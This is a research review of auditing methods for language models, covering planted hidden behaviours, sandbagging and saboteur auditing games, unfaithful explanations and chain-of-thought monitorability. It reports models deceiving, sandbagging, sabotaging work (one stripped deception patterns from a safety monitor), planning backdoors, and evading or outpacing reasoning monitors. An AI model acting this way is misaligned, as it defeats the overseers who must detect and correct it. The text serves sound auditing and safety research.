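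How much white-box tools helped also depended on how the models were trained. On document-trained models that had learned to imitate evasive answers, the five white-box tools averaged 46.9%, compared with 40.2% for plain chat. On the corresponding models trained on demonstrations, they made almost no difference. On models trained to conceal with KTO, they averaged 3.5 to 3.8 points worse than plain chat. The hardest group was the models trained on demonstrations and then with KTO, where no tool of either type improved on plain chat by more than 2.1 points.

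The best white-box tools were activation oracles and a form of steering towards confession, which each beat plain chat on 8 of the 14 behaviours. Sparse autoencoders and the logit lens helped little on average but could help in individual cases. For example, one group of models was sceptical of AI regulation, but only when discussing specific legislation. For a document-trained model in this group, the agent identified the behaviour in 1 of 16 runs with chat alone and in 8 with a sparse autoencoder, whose active features included AI governance and criticism of government. It succeeded in 14 runs with an activation oracle, but in 15 with each of two of the automated black-box tools.

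None of the white-box tools helped the agent with the models that favoured Anthropic researchers, but user sampling with generated prompts did. When the agent had these models write the user's side of a conversation, they produced users who claimed to work at Anthropic. The agent then compared how the models treated people from different AI companies, and found the bias in 15 of 16 runs on a model trained on documents and 14 of 16 on one trained on demonstrations.

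AuditBench gives good evidence that automated outside testing was the most productive method for this agent on these models, but much weaker evidence that activations contain less information about hidden behaviour than answers do.

### Evidence that the agent failed to use

One reason for this caution is what Sheshadri and colleagues call a tool-to-agent gap. They checked separately whether each tool's output contained enough information to identify the hidden behaviour. Tools that did well in this check often failed to improve the agent's success rate.

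In two-thirds of the runs where the agent had plain text completion, it never tried the tool. With this plain version, the agent found the behaviours that the automated version reliably uncovered in document-trained models only about 15% of the time. Both versions used the same technique, so the difference came from having a program generate the prompts and run them all.

A tool can also distract the agent. Models steered towards honesty often confessed to misconduct they had not committed, and the agent pursued these false leads. Access to Petri's conversations helped the agent find some behaviours but made it worse at finding others. It found the habit of agreeing with users' mistakes in 41 of 64 runs with Petri, compared with 17 without. But it found a concern for animal welfare, which led models to withhold information, in only 37 runs with Petri, compared with 60 without. Agents that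 read Petri's summaries asked the model about a third as many questions of their own.

In other runs the agent had the evidence but misunderstood it. For the models that faked programming solutions, a sparse autoencoder identified features related to the input and output formats of competitive programming problems. The agent then asked general questions about puzzles and code, and never tested for the specific trick. It also misread evidence from outside testing. Petri's summaries described one model becoming increasingly enthusiastic during a conversation, but the agent took this for flattery.

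A more capable investigator might make better use of all these tools, and Sheshadri and colleagues expect that the choice of support software may matter less as agents improve. That could change the ranking, because the top-ranked black-box tools had already done much of the agent's work for it. The researchers filtered the output of the sparse autoencoder and the activation oracle, which was too long and noisy to use directly, but the agent still had to interpret it.

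### Telling a guilty model from an innocent one

Every model in AuditBench has a hidden behaviour, and an agent that identifies it is not penalised for nine other wrong guesses. A real auditor may be examining a model that has no hidden behaviour, so she also needs to avoid reporting one that isn't there.

*Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025) tested this with models that sandbag, or deliberately underperform, as a model might do to hide a dangerous ability. One team built models that scored lower unless the prompt contained a password. The password had to raise the score on at least one task by 10 percentage points or more. The team could also build models that didn't sandbag but were designed to look suspicious. Sheshadri and colleagues report that black-box access was not enough to identify the sandbagging models. This isn't surprising, because a low score from a sandbagging model looks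 the same as one from a model that lacks the ability.

Outside testing did better in a game at Anthropic in which the saboteur models did not try to hide their sabotage. In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) tested whether the behavioural tests that Anthropic runs before releasing a model would catch one that sabotaged the company's own work. They trained three saboteurs from a version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 and added two benign models. The sabotage included deleting data and making changes that broke code. In one test, a model asked to repair a crashing safety monitor responded by removing the patterns the monitor used to detect deception.

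Petri generated about 2,100 test conversations from around 700 starting instructions. Bowman, who does the same job in Anthropic's real audits, had two hours to decide which of five models were saboteurs without knowing how each had been trained. He classified all five correctly, putting the probability of being a saboteur above 97% for each saboteur and below 50% for each benign model.

The automated audit alone identified only one of the three saboteurs. Its average scores for the other two were no worse than for the benign models, which also misbehaved erratically, and its written report didn't flag them either. Bowman found the evidence by reading the individual conversations with the highest scores, some of which included explicit statements of an intention to sabotage. An audit that reports only aggregate behaviour can therefore miss a model even when several of its conversations contain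 incriminating evidence. The audit missed these two partly because the benign models misbehaved so often. Treutlein and colleagues say it would have succeeded alone if the benign models had behaved as well as the released Sonnet 4.5.

The audit missed some evidence even with saboteurs that had not learned to conceal anything. When researchers gave one saboteur the raw text "The next time I'm deployed", it continued with a plan to insert vulnerabilities and backdoors. Bowman did not find this during the game, although finding it required no access to the model's activations.

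### When a model gives a false account of itself

The strongest case for reading a model's internals is that the model's own statements may be false. *Pando* (Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues, 2026) tests this situation with 720 small models trained to make yes-or-no decisions, such as whether to buy a car, from ten facts. Each model followed a hidden decision tree that used between one and four of the facts. Some models learned to explain their decisions truthfully, some learned to give a false explanation based on other facts, and some received no training in explanation.

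An investigator saw ten of a model's decisions, chosen at random, and had to predict its decisions in other cases. Zhong and colleagues prove a limit on how much a white-box tool can help with this. Let D be the ten decisions, V the model's explanation, W the tool's output, X a new case and Y the model's decision on it. If Acc is the best accuracy that anyone could achieve with the information in brackets, then

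0 ≤ Acc(D, V, W) − Acc(D, V) ≤ √[½ × I(Y; W | D, V, X)]

Here I(…) measures how much the tool reveals about the decision beyond what the investigator could already infer. If the model's explanation reveals the whole rule, I(…) is zero and no tool can improve the prediction. Researchers who never ask the model to explain itself may therefore credit a white-box tool with information that a simple question would have produced.

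The percentages below are the investigator's average accuracy. In all but the last row, the investigator was a pair of language models, one to infer the rule and one to apply it.

| Information besides the ten decisions | No training in explanation | True explanations | False explanations |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 75.0% | 73.0% | 75.0% |
| The model's own explanation | 76.4% | 81.8% | 73.1% |
| Relevance patching | 79.7% | 79.4% | 78.7% |
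| Logit lens | 74.6% | 72.8% | 75.5% |
| Sparse autoencoder | 74.9% | 72.0% | 74.9% |
| Circuit tracing | 73.3% | 70.7% | 75.5% |
| None, but a program searches for decision trees that fit | 77.1% | 76.3% | 78.5% |

Asking the model to explain its decisions was the best method when its explanations were true and the worst when they were false. Relevance patching and plain gradients were the only white-box methods that reliably helped. Both score each fact by its effect on the output, much as feature attributions do for a loan applicant. With only three decisions to learn from instead of ten, relevance patching raised accuracy by about 10 points for models that gave false explanations or had not been trained to explain their decisions.

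The other tools mostly reflected what a fact was about, whether or not the model used it. In a sample of 80 models, whether a fact belonged to the hidden rule accounted for 56% of the variation in relevance patching's scores but only 2% for the logit lens. For the logit lens, which fact was being scored accounted for 47%. Zhong and colleagues also had an AI agent look for a better method. After 78 attempts over about 25 hours, it had improved on relevance patching by only 1 or 2 points.

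The last row of the table weakens the case for white-box access. The program was given only the ten decisions and the fact that the rule was a decision tree, yet it came within 0.2 points of relevance patching on the models that lied. The auditor in *XAudit* had the same advantage when she knew what type of model a company used. A real auditor can't know in advance what form a language model's hidden behaviour takes, so relevance patching may be more useful in practice than its narrow lead suggests. But Pando can't show this, because its hidden rules depend on ten labelled facts and a real model's behaviour usually doesn't.

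### How the training method changes what investigators find

These studies can guide real audits only if planted behaviours resemble the ones that language models develop by themselves. A behaviour that researchers add at the end of training, using data about little else, may leave unusually clear traces in the model's activations.

In *The Model Organism Lottery*, Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026) planted the same behaviours in several ways and compared how visible each version was to white-box tools. They used three harmless quirks: false beliefs about baking cakes, a preference for Italian food, and a habit of mentioning submarines in conversations about the military. They adjusted the training so that models with the same quirk showed it about equally often, because a stronger quirk would be easier to find regardless of how it was planted.

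Some models learned their quirk in a more realistic way. The researchers altered the data for preference training, the stage of a model's original training in which it learns from pairs of better and worse answers. They then repeated that stage, so that the model picked up the quirk along with everything else. They also trained fresh models, called "students", on the answers of models that already had the quirk. The table gives the average success rate of an investigator using activation oracles.

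| How the model got its quirk | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Direct training, average of all methods | 41.1% |
| Preference training within the original training | 10.8% |
| Student of a model trained on demonstrations | 28.9% |
| Student of a model trained on documents | 21.7% |
| Student of a model that had preference training | 5.6% |

Students may be harder to read because they learn the quirk from another model's ordinary answers instead of from odd, specially written texts. Other changes had less predictable effects. Researchers had recommended mixing unrelated material into the training data to make quirks harder to find. This substantially lowered the oracles' success in two of eight comparisons, raised it in two and made little difference in four. The ranking of training methods also changed with the quirk, the tool and the underlying model.

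Even these low rates may overstate how well the tools would work on a commercial model. The tools could compare each model with a version that lacked the quirk, and they generally did worse without that comparison. An auditor of a commercial model often has no such version. The study can't show whether outside testing would have done better, because the researchers deliberately chose models whose ordinary answers revealed little about their quirks. The models were also small, with about a billion parameters, and a quirk such as a fondness for Italian food may leave different traces from an intention to deceive.

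Planting a behaviour can also make it harder to find if the training damages the model. Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026), in *How to Train Your Model Organism*, examined models from both Pando and *The Model Organism Lottery*. A sample of the Pando models achieved only 85.7% of the original model's score in general conversation, and their written reasoning was easy to distinguish from the original's. One had learned so thoroughly to answer "yes" or "no" that it gave no reasons when asked. Such damage makes outside testing harder too.

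Wang and colleagues retrained 80 of these models by preference training, which restored much of the lost ability. The logit lens improved most on the models that recovered most. Among 19 models from *The Model Organism Lottery*, the logit lens also worked better on those with more general knowledge (correlation 0.76). Its poor results in Pando may therefore be partly due to damaged models, though these correlations don't prove that the damage caused the failures.

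The two studies seem to conflict. In one, more realistic training made quirks harder to find with activation oracles, while in the other, more realistic models were easier to read with the logit lens. Wang and colleagues found both patterns in a third set of models, whose answers to medical questions had become biased by a patient's sex, age or race. More of the bias was detectable in the activations of race-biased models with better medical knowledge, but less was detectable in sex-biased models that were better at conversation.

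An AI auditor investigated 163 of these medical models. All three white-box tools helped it find the racial bias, but steering made it worse at finding the age bias. Outside questioning tended to work better the more often a model mentioned the patient's sex, age or race in its written reasoning, with a correlation of 0.79 between the frequency of these mentions and the auditor's score. Whether outside testing or white-box tools work better can therefore depend on whether a model writes down its reasons.

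### Behaviour that nobody planted

Some findings come from models with no planted behaviours. Before releasing Claude 4, Anthropic had an agent hold hundreds of probing conversations with it in parallel. The agent found several behaviours that Anthropic later described in its safety report, including a tendency for conversations to drift into what the company called "spiritual bliss". In a separate test, the same agent found 7 of 10 planted behaviours, but people had to read many transcripts to confirm them.

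An auditor can also look for what a model learned by comparing its answers at different points in its training. Chen, Koyejo and Guestrin (2026), in *Discovering Implicit Large Language Model Alignment Objectives*, had a language model describe how the answers changed from one saved version to the next, and kept the descriptions that best accounted for the reward model's scores. In a case study with a publicly available reward model, the method showed that training had made the model being trained more willing to discuss illegal acts, a change that other methods rarely detected. The method doesn't read activations, but it needs the saved versions and the reward scores, which outside auditors usually have to get from the developer.

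Anthropic also used white-box tools on a commercial model, Claude Mythos Preview, and found signs of test awareness in its activations that did not appear in its text. Nobody had planted this awareness, so there was no known answer against which to count false alarms or missed cases.

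## Do explanations of a language model's answers predict what it will do?

Anthropic found signs of test awareness in Claude Mythos Preview, but nobody had planted them, so there was no known cause to check them against. Researchers who explain a language model's ordinary answers have the same problem. They rarely know the true cause of an answer, and a convincing explanation may have little to do with it. They can still test the explanation, because a correct one should help someone predict how the model will respond when the question changes.

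Chen, Zhong and colleagues (2023), in *Do Models Explain Themselves?*, use the term counterfactual simulatability for how well an explanation lets people predict a model's answers to related questions. In one of their examples, GPT-4 answered that it is hard to get a BLT, a sandwich that contains bacon, in Casablanca, and explained that people in Morocco, a Muslim country, don't commonly eat pork. A reader would expect it to say that pork belly is hard to find there too, but it said that it isn't. The explanation was factually correct but gave the reader a false idea of how the model would behave.

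### Testing an explanation by prediction

To measure this, Chen and colleagues had a language model write questions related to the original one. People who had read the explanation decided which answer, if any, it implied for each question. The main measure is

precision = questions where the model gives the implied answer ÷ questions where the explanation implies an answer

If an explanation implies answers to eight of ten related questions, and the model gives six of those answers, the explanation's precision is 75%. A second measure, generality, is higher when the questions the explanation covers differ more from one another.

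People don't always agree on what an explanation implies. A model that was asked whether monkeys outlive humans explained its answer by comparing their average lifespans. Some readers thought the explanation implied an answer about turtles and sharks, while others thought it didn't because it gave no lifespan for either.

Explanations by GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 had a precision of about 80% on yes-or-no questions, which Chen and colleagues consider low. Explanations that the models wrote before answering were not substantially better than those they wrote afterwards. Precision was also unrelated to how plausible people found an explanation, so training models to write explanations that people like may not make the explanations more informative.

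A precision of 80% doesn't show that the explanations helped, because a reader might have guessed many of the answers without them. *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026) therefore collects predictions from people and language models before and after they see an explanation.

Longer answers are harder to predict. *Counterfactual Simulatability of LLM Explanations for Generation Tasks* (2025) gives the example of a model whose explanation is that a news summary should include the key event. A reader can predict that the model's summary of an article on the opening of the Paris Olympics will mention the ceremony, but can't predict the exact wording. For free text, the test therefore has to be whether a reader can predict some property of the answer.

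### Explaining one mistake with hundreds of tests

Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would This Change Your Answer?*, applied this idea to mistakes and oddities that nobody had planted. Their program, CHIVE (Counterfactual Hypothesis Investigation Via Edits), works in four steps:

1. It collects 30 responses from a model to each of several thousand prompts, most of them from real conversations between users and chatbots.
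2. Claude Opus 4.6 reads the responses and flags unexpected behaviour that appears in at least 30% of the responses to a prompt. It also writes a yes-or-no question, which another model uses from then on to count how often the behaviour occurs.
3. An agent makes 5 to 15 edits to the prompt to test possible causes, and collects a new batch of responses after each edit.
4. A judge, also based on Opus, scores how well the results support the agent's explanation. Karvonen and colleagues discard explanations with low scores.

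In one case, a user had asked Gemma 3 27B, an open model from Google, to explain an animation script. The script contained a function, randomNum(max, min), that multiplies a random fraction by the first number, rounds down and adds the second. With the inputs 10 and 2, it returns whole numbers from 2 to 11. Gemma misstated the range in 26 of 30 responses, for example by claiming that the function returned 2 to 9. When the agent renamed the two parameters "a" and "b", Gemma made the mistake in only 1 of 30. The other edits narrowed down the cause:

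| Edit to the prompt | Responses with the wrong range |
|---|---|
| None | 87% |
| Rename both parameters "a" and "b" | 3% |
| Rename only "max", as "a" | 17% |
| Rename only "min", as "offset" | 7% |
| Rename them "upper" and "lower" | 57% |
| Rename them "range" and "offset" | 20% |
| Remove the rest of the script | 93% |
| Add a comment on what each parameter does | 73% |
| Ask Gemma to find bugs | 43% |

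The fall from 87% to 3% has a margin of error of about 14 percentage points, so chance can't explain it. The agent concluded that Gemma relied on the parameter names instead of the arithmetic. "Max" and "min" together suggest the limits of a range, as do "upper" and "lower". The error was about as common without the rest of the script, so the rest of the script was not the cause.

Every number in this explanation is a rate over a batch of responses, which is also what an audit of behaviour measures. Each edit is a version of the paired test that changes a parameter name instead of the name on a résumé. Auditing and explaining therefore overlap, because enough small, controlled tests can explain a particular answer. These tests require only black-box access, and Karvonen and colleagues put the cost at about $1 to $2 per investigation, excluding the cost of running the model under study.

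The investigation still covers a different population from an audit. All of the responses came from variations on one prompt, so they can't show how often Gemma misreads functions in the code that users give it. Measuring that would take a sample of users' functions. The explanation also covers only which parts of the prompt affect the answer, not the computation inside Gemma or the training data that produced the habit.

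Karvonen and colleagues warn that many of the written explanations are probably partly wrong or leave out important causes, so in their later experiments they use only the measured effects of the edits as the correct answers.

### Activation tools against a plain reading

If a tool could read the cause of an answer from the model's activations, nobody would need to run the edits. To test whether tools can do this, Karvonen and colleagues turned the edits into claims of the form "this edit would change how often the behaviour occurs by at least 30 percentage points". They counted a claim as true if the measured change was at least 50 points and as false if it was at most 15. They left out cases in between, where chance could easily affect whether a claim counted as true.

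An AI agent read the original conversation and estimated the probability that each claim was true. It had either the conversation alone or up to five uses of one of three tools: an activation oracle, a sparse autoencoder, or a natural-language autoencoder, which describes the activations at a chosen word in ordinary English. All three kinds of tool had helped investigators in earlier auditing games. The table shows how often the agent rated a random true claim as more probable than a random false one, so guessing would score 0.5. All the claims are about Gemma.

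| Information available | GPT-5.5 as the agent | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Claude Opus 4.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conversation only | 0.819 | 0.793 | 0.814 |
| With activation oracle | 0.810 | 0.784 | 0.810 |
| With natural-language autoencoder | 0.812 | 0.654 | 0.808 |
| With sparse autoencoder | 0.809 | 0.746 | 0.812 |

None of the tools worked better than reading the conversation, and two of them made Gemini perform considerably worse. The tools also failed to help on a second, smaller model, Qwen3-8B. More tool calls didn't change the result, nor did Claude Fable 5's overnight attempt to find better prompts and settings.

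The tools usually detected both the part of the prompt that mattered and the behaviour, but not the connection between them. The natural-language autoencoder's output included the causal link for only three of 479 claims about edits that changed the behaviour.

Without that link, the agent could draw the wrong conclusion from evidence that looked accurate. When a user asked what goals people set on Twitch, a video-streaming site, Gemma looked up the channel "xqc", which the user had not mentioned. Gemma had copied the name from the default setting of an unrelated tool. The descriptions of Gemma's activations mentioned famous streamers, and xqc is one, so the agent wrongly predicted that changing the default would make no difference. The agent had predicted correctly when it was given only the conversation.

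Karvonen and colleagues suggest that the same tools do better in auditing games because a planted behaviour often shows up in the activations as a topic that appears nowhere in the prompt. The cause of a natural mistake is usually in the prompt itself, which the agent can already read.

The result has several limits:

- The agent could read activations but not change them, because changing them would come close to running the experiment it had to predict. The study therefore didn't test steering.
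- The main comparison covers only two models.
- Karvonen and colleagues kept only claims with a concrete cause and a reproducible effect, which reduced the Gemma set from 4,433 claims to 1,294. The tools didn't help on the full set either, but even that set contains only behaviour that the investigating agent could study by editing prompts.

The tools matter most where no such edit exists, for example when an auditor wants to know whether a model's behaviour was affected by an awareness of being tested that it never wrote about. Failure on easier cases is a bad sign for these harder ones, but it doesn't prove that the tools will fail on them, because reading the conversation would presumably be less informative in the harder cases too.

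### Does a model's written reasoning reveal what influenced it?

Before they answer, many language models write out their reasoning, which researchers call the chain of thought. This text may not be faithful, meaning that it may not match what drove the answer, even though it reads like an explanation.

Researchers usually test this by asking a model a multiple-choice question twice, once normally and once with a hint such as "A Stanford professor thinks the answer is (B)". If the model switches to B, the hint influenced it, and a complete account of its reasoning would mention the hint. An early study of this kind, *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (Turpin and colleagues, 2023), found that models almost never mentioned it.

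Models trained to reason at length do better, but still leave out a lot. In Anthropic's 2025 tests, when the models used a hint, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it 25% of the time and DeepSeek R1 39% of the time, according to Exame's *IA escreve justificativas falsas para as próprias respostas* (2026). When Anthropic rewarded models for choosing wrong answers that matched the hints, they often made up justifications for those answers instead of mentioning the hints.

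These rates can vary for the same model because faithfulness also depends on the task and on how the reasoning is structured, according to the review of earlier work in *Lie to Me* (2026). The same review cites evidence that a model's reasoning may be more faithful than the output its users see. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) studies this difference between reasoning and answers in models whose weights are public. A user who sees only the answer could miss an influence that only the reasoning mentions.

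In *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, Zaman and Srivastava (2025) object that leaving out a hint doesn't make an explanation false. A written account has to compress a huge computation into a few sentences, so it may be incomplete without being unfaithful. In some of the models they tested, more than half of the chains of thought that failed the hint test counted as faithful by other measures. When models could use more computation to answer, they mentioned the hint in up to 90% of cases in some settings.

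This is a good reason not to treat every omission as deception, but an incomplete account can still mislead readers. If the hint changed the answer, a reader who doesn't know about it will wrongly predict the model's answer when the hint is removed.

Unfaithful reasoning also occurs without planted hints. Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues (2025), in *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful*, looked for contradictions, such as a model arguing for "yes" both when asked whether X is greater than Y and when asked whether Y is greater than X. Karvonen and colleagues found another kind of unfaithful reasoning when they ran CHIVE on a version of Qwen3-8B that writes out its reasoning. A user had asked the model to pick two shows from a list of 14 and write a story about them. The model chose *Phineas and Ferb* in all 30 responses, and its reasoning cited the show's popularity.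 But the show was first on the list, and when the agent moved it to the end, the model chose it in only 4 of 30 responses.

### Reasoning that monitors can use

Developers also read chains of thought to catch misconduct, and for this purpose the text need not be a faithful explanation. The UK AI Security Institute's *Technical primer* (2026) defines monitorability as the degree to which people can tell what a system is doing, and whether it is working as intended, from its actions, outputs and other evidence. If a model writes "I'll delete the failing test", a monitor can act on that even if the text gives no reason for the cheating. In *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025) recommended that developers invest in this kind of monitoring, but warned that it misses some misbehaviour and might not last.

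In March 2026, OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that's good* presented this weakness as reassuring, since a model that can't control its reasoning will find it harder to hide anything there. But OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) stated that GPT-6 Astra, released that September, was less monitorable than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra was better at controlling its chain of thought and less likely to include incriminating information in it.

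Financial Express' *AI can explain how it ‘thinks’* reports that, when reasoning was about 1,000 tokens long, Astra followed instructions to alter its reasoning in 60.9% of cases, compared with 16.1% for Sol and 1.7% for the earlier GPT-5.5 Thinking.

When OpenAI pushed Astra to evade its monitors, the model could deliberately underperform without being caught and could sometimes carry out sabotage undetected. The company stressed that the evidence of evasion came largely from tests that instructed the model to evade, and that Astra broke security and safety restrictions less often than Sol overall. It also found no sign of hidden messages in ordinary-looking reasoning. But *Astra is hard to monitor* quotes a passage from OpenAI's system card reporting that monitorability fell even when nobody had asked the model to hide anything.

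A model can also avoid leaving evidence by writing less. According to 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), AISI found that Astra could solve problems that would take a strong student in mathematics competitions about 40 minutes without writing out any working, compared with a limit of about 6 minutes for earlier models. In *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026), OpenAI expects models to become harder to monitor through their reasoning as they become more intelligent. It bases this on how well models reason without writing and how well they control what they write, and acknowledges that both are imperfect guides. *The First Few Tokens Matter* (2026) found that the relationship between control and monitorability across 12 models varied with the task and the test, which supports OpenAI's caution.

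OpenAI still monitors chains of thought. Whenever staff use Astra with tools, its monitors read them along with the model's actions, and can alert people who are able to stop the work. OpenAI set up a similar system for customers' use of Astra with tools. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) adds that the company checks monitorability during training and before deployment. But OpenAI concluded from the Astra results that it also needs ways to audit models without relying on their written reasoning.

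Letting a monitor read a model's reasoning as well as its actions doesn't always help it catch violations. Exame describes a simulation by AISI in which one OpenAI model, GPT-6.2 Astra, checked records of GPT-6 Astra's actions. It missed 19% of the records that contained a violation. When it could also read the full chain of thought, it missed 51%. OpenAI didn't say how many records there were or explain the difference, so this is weak evidence about monitoring in general. A monitor may accept a plausible justification for an action that it would otherwise have flagged. In other experiments, reading the reasoning revealed problems that the actions alone did not.

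### Can models learn to predict themselves?

Karvonen and colleagues also used CHIVE's results as training data. They showed a model one of its own conversations and asked whether a particular edit to the prompt would change its behaviour. They trained it on tens of thousands of such questions, with the measured results as the correct answers.

They then tested it on hints, which its training had not included. In one test, users described a personal dispute and gave their own opinion of who was in the wrong. The model had to predict whether it would have reached a different verdict without that opinion. Before training, Qwen3-8B answered "yes" every time, so its predictions were uninformative. After training, it answered "yes" in 82% of the cases where the opinion had changed the verdict and 9% of those where it hadn't. Claude Opus 4.8, given the same conversations, did so in 67% and 12%.

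A much larger model, Qwen3.5-397B, also improved, but it still answered "yes" too rarely, identifying only 11% of the cases where the user's opinion had mattered. On new CHIVE cases, including some from a different source of prompts, both trained models predicted their own behaviour about as well as Opus did.

This doesn't show that the models had learned to observe their own workings. If they had, a model should predict itself better than another model can after the same training. Karvonen and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B and Llama 3.1 8B on data about themselves and about each other, and found no such advantage. Earlier studies of hints had mixed results, and one found an advantage with the same two models.

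Karvonen and colleagues separately trained models to explain their behaviour in their own words. Such explanations would be more useful because they could suggest a cause that nobody had thought to test. The larger model's accuracy at recognising when a hint had influenced it rose from 59% to 68%. But Qwen3-8B learned to cite the hint whether or not it had mattered. In the personal disputes, it attributed its verdict to the user's opinion in 84% of the cases where the opinion had mattered and in 82% of those where it hadn't.

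Other language models tried to predict the effects of edits in new CHIVE cases, with and without these explanations. The explanations helped the weakest predictors but made the strongest ones worse, because the explanations were specific, confident and often wrong.

Karvonen and colleagues contrast this with *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026), which found that models' explanations of their own decisions helped predict their behaviour. That study asked models to classify cases described in tables. An explanation there only has to identify which of a few listed facts mattered, whereas almost any phrase in a long conversation could be the cause of a model's answer.

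## How much access do auditors need, and who controls what they report?

Most researchers who test explanations or search for hidden behaviour have the weights of the models they study. Outside auditors of a commercial model get only the access that its developer grants or the law requires, and they often need the developer's approval to publish anything. People who work on audits disagree about how much access is enough.

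### Is black-box access enough?

Casper and colleagues argue that an auditor who can only submit inputs and read outputs can't audit a system rigorously. A language model accepts far more inputs than anyone could try, so she has to guess which ones matter. She also can't examine the system's parts separately, such as the model and the filter that blocks its harmful answers. Her results may mislead her, because a system can pass a statistical test for discrimination while its reasoning is still biased. A developer that knows the test can correct only the answers it checks. Casper and colleagues add that explanations made without access to a model's internals are often unreliable, and that a list of bad outputs does little to help the developer fix the cause.

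Cathy O'Neil, a professional algorithm auditor, rejected all five points in *Black box auditing is fine* (2024), a post on her blog, mathbabe. She uses all the historical data she can get, which show how a system treated real people, so she doesn't guess at inputs. She agrees that a black-box audit can't isolate the faulty part of a system or show how to repair it, but she thinks an auditor's job is only to decide whether something is going wrong. An auditor who also earned money from repairs, she argues, would have a reason to find only fixable problems. If a system consistently passes a good set of discrimination tests, O'Neil doesn't care how it reasons, and she considers explanations of algorithms almost always nonsense.

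O'Neil has the better argument about the lender's approval gap. The gap is measured from the lender's decisions, so an auditor who has them doesn't need the model's weights. But O'Neil gets her data from companies or through regulators that insist on it, and Casper and colleagues would class much of that as outside-the-box access. Her own example of a harm that an audit should catch is Optum's treatment of Black patients. Obermeyer and colleagues found the bias in Optum's hospital risk score by using patients' health records, not selection rates.

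Her approach works less well for a language model that nobody has used yet, because there are no historical data. The failures that worry auditors most may also be very rare, or appear only when someone deliberately provokes them. With the weights, an auditor can calculate how small changes to an input would affect the output, and follow those changes towards an input that makes the model fail. Without them, she can estimate the same thing from a large number of queries, or find an attack on an open model and hope that it works on the target. (It sometimes does. Casper and colleagues note that several of the most effective attacks on GPT-4 and Claude 2 came from open models.)

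An auditor with the weights can also train the model further. Developers teach models to refuse dangerous requests, but further training on a small number of harmful examples can undo almost all of that teaching. An auditor who only counts refusals would miss this weakness, which matters if the weights leak or if the developer lets customers train the model on their own data.

Goyal and colleagues cite the 2025 auditing game with a hidden objective, where access seemed to decide the result. The one team that failed had only API access, a form of black-box access. The successful teams had both the weights and the training data, so either could have made the difference.

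Companies worry that this kind of access could expose their trade secrets. Casper and colleagues suggest several safeguards. A company could run the auditor's code on its own servers without handing over the weights, although some outputs would let the auditor reconstruct parts of the model. It could also have auditors work in a secure room on its premises, much as the International Atomic Energy Agency sends inspectors to nuclear sites. Or it could bind them to the confidentiality rules that financial auditors follow.

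### Measuring what access is worth

Goyal and colleagues tested how much an auditor gains from more access, compared with more queries or more computing power. Their auditor is a probe, a small neural network that learns to do one audit task. They trained it with many combinations of the three resources and recorded its accuracy with each. If two combinations give the same accuracy, one resource can replace another, so an auditor who can't get a model's activations might ask for more queries instead. The researchers needed complete access to every model and the correct answer to every audit question, which a real auditor never has.

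The first task was to estimate the gap between two groups' average predictions. The researchers trained 1,650 small classifiers, each with five inputs, and gave the probe the answers to between 4 and 100 queries. A larger probe reduced the average error by 2 to 10 percentage points, depending on the number of queries. For probes with at least 10,000 parameters, more queries reduced the error by 4 to 10 points. Access to the classifier's internals reduced the error by only 1 to 3 points.

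This supports O'Neil's view of the approval gap, but the finding about computing power may not apply to ordinary audits. An auditor who knows each applicant's group can calculate the gap by subtracting one group's average from the other's, without training a neural network.

In the second task, the company cheats by returning the model's response to a different input. For example, the regulator might submit a woman's file to the lender and get back the model's response to another file. Goyal and colleagues built such false responses for 1,500 classifiers by choosing the closest input that got the opposite decision with similar confidence. The probe took one query and one response as input and predicted whether the response was the model's answer to that query.

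The probe was scored by AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which is the chance that it gives a random false response a higher suspicion score than a random honest one. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect probe scores 1. Given only yes-or-no decisions, the probe scored about 0.50 regardless of its size or the number of queries. Adding the model's raw score raised the average by 0.08, the hidden layer nearest the output added another 0.06, and the layer nearest the input added 0.05. The middle layer added almost nothing. The resulting average of about 0.69 is still too low to accuse a lender over one response.

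Access matters here because a yes-or-no decision doesn't show which file produced it, while the layer nearest the input probably still contains information about that file. A dishonest company could try to fake the internals too, but it would have to make several layers consistent with one another and with the query.

### Detecting lies the probe has never seen

The third task was to detect lies by four open language models with 24 to 72 billion parameters. In the training examples, a user asked whether a statement was true, and hidden instructions told the model either to answer truthfully or to deceive. A reply counted as a lie if the model had instructions to deceive and gave a wrong answer about a statement it otherwise got right. The probe's input did not include the instructions.

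Most of the benefit of access came from a single hidden layer, the one nearest the output. It raised the AUROC by 0.13 on average, and each further layer added 0.01 or less. More examples helped most when the probe had no hidden layers, but they didn't fully make up for the missing access:

| | 100 examples | 3,000 examples |
|---|---|---|
| No hidden layers | about 0.73 | 0.90 |
| One hidden layer | 0.92 | 0.98 |

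The averages hide large differences between models. With only the text of the replies, the probe scored 0.91 on Google's Gemma but 0.78 on Mistral. Mistral was also the only model where deeper layers kept helping the probe and where extra examples could replace access to the hidden layers. A law that set the same level of access for every model would therefore give auditors more than they need for some models and too little for others.

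A real auditor doesn't know in advance what kind of lie to look for, so Goyal and colleagues tested the trained probes on three other kinds, including denying knowledge when the user states a harmful purpose. With full access and the most data, the average AUROC fell from 0.99 on familiar lies to 0.67 on unfamiliar ones. The probes for Llama and Mistral did no better than chance on one kind, in which models deliberately choose a different answer under such pressure.

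The fall in AUROC from 0.99 to 0.67 matters more in practice than it might appear. If the probe's scores for lies and honest replies follow bell curves of equal width, and the auditor accepts false alarms on 10% of honest replies, she would catch about 98% of the lies at an AUROC of 0.99 but about 25% at 0.67.

Beyond about 560 examples, extra data improved the probes' scores on familiar kinds of lie but reduced them on most unfamiliar kinds. Access to the hidden layers also reduced scores on one kind of lie. This is probably because the probes had partly learned to detect an instruction to lie, which is absent when a model lies for some other reason. A regulator would not solve this problem by demanding more access and more data, because the auditor mainly needs varied examples of lying.

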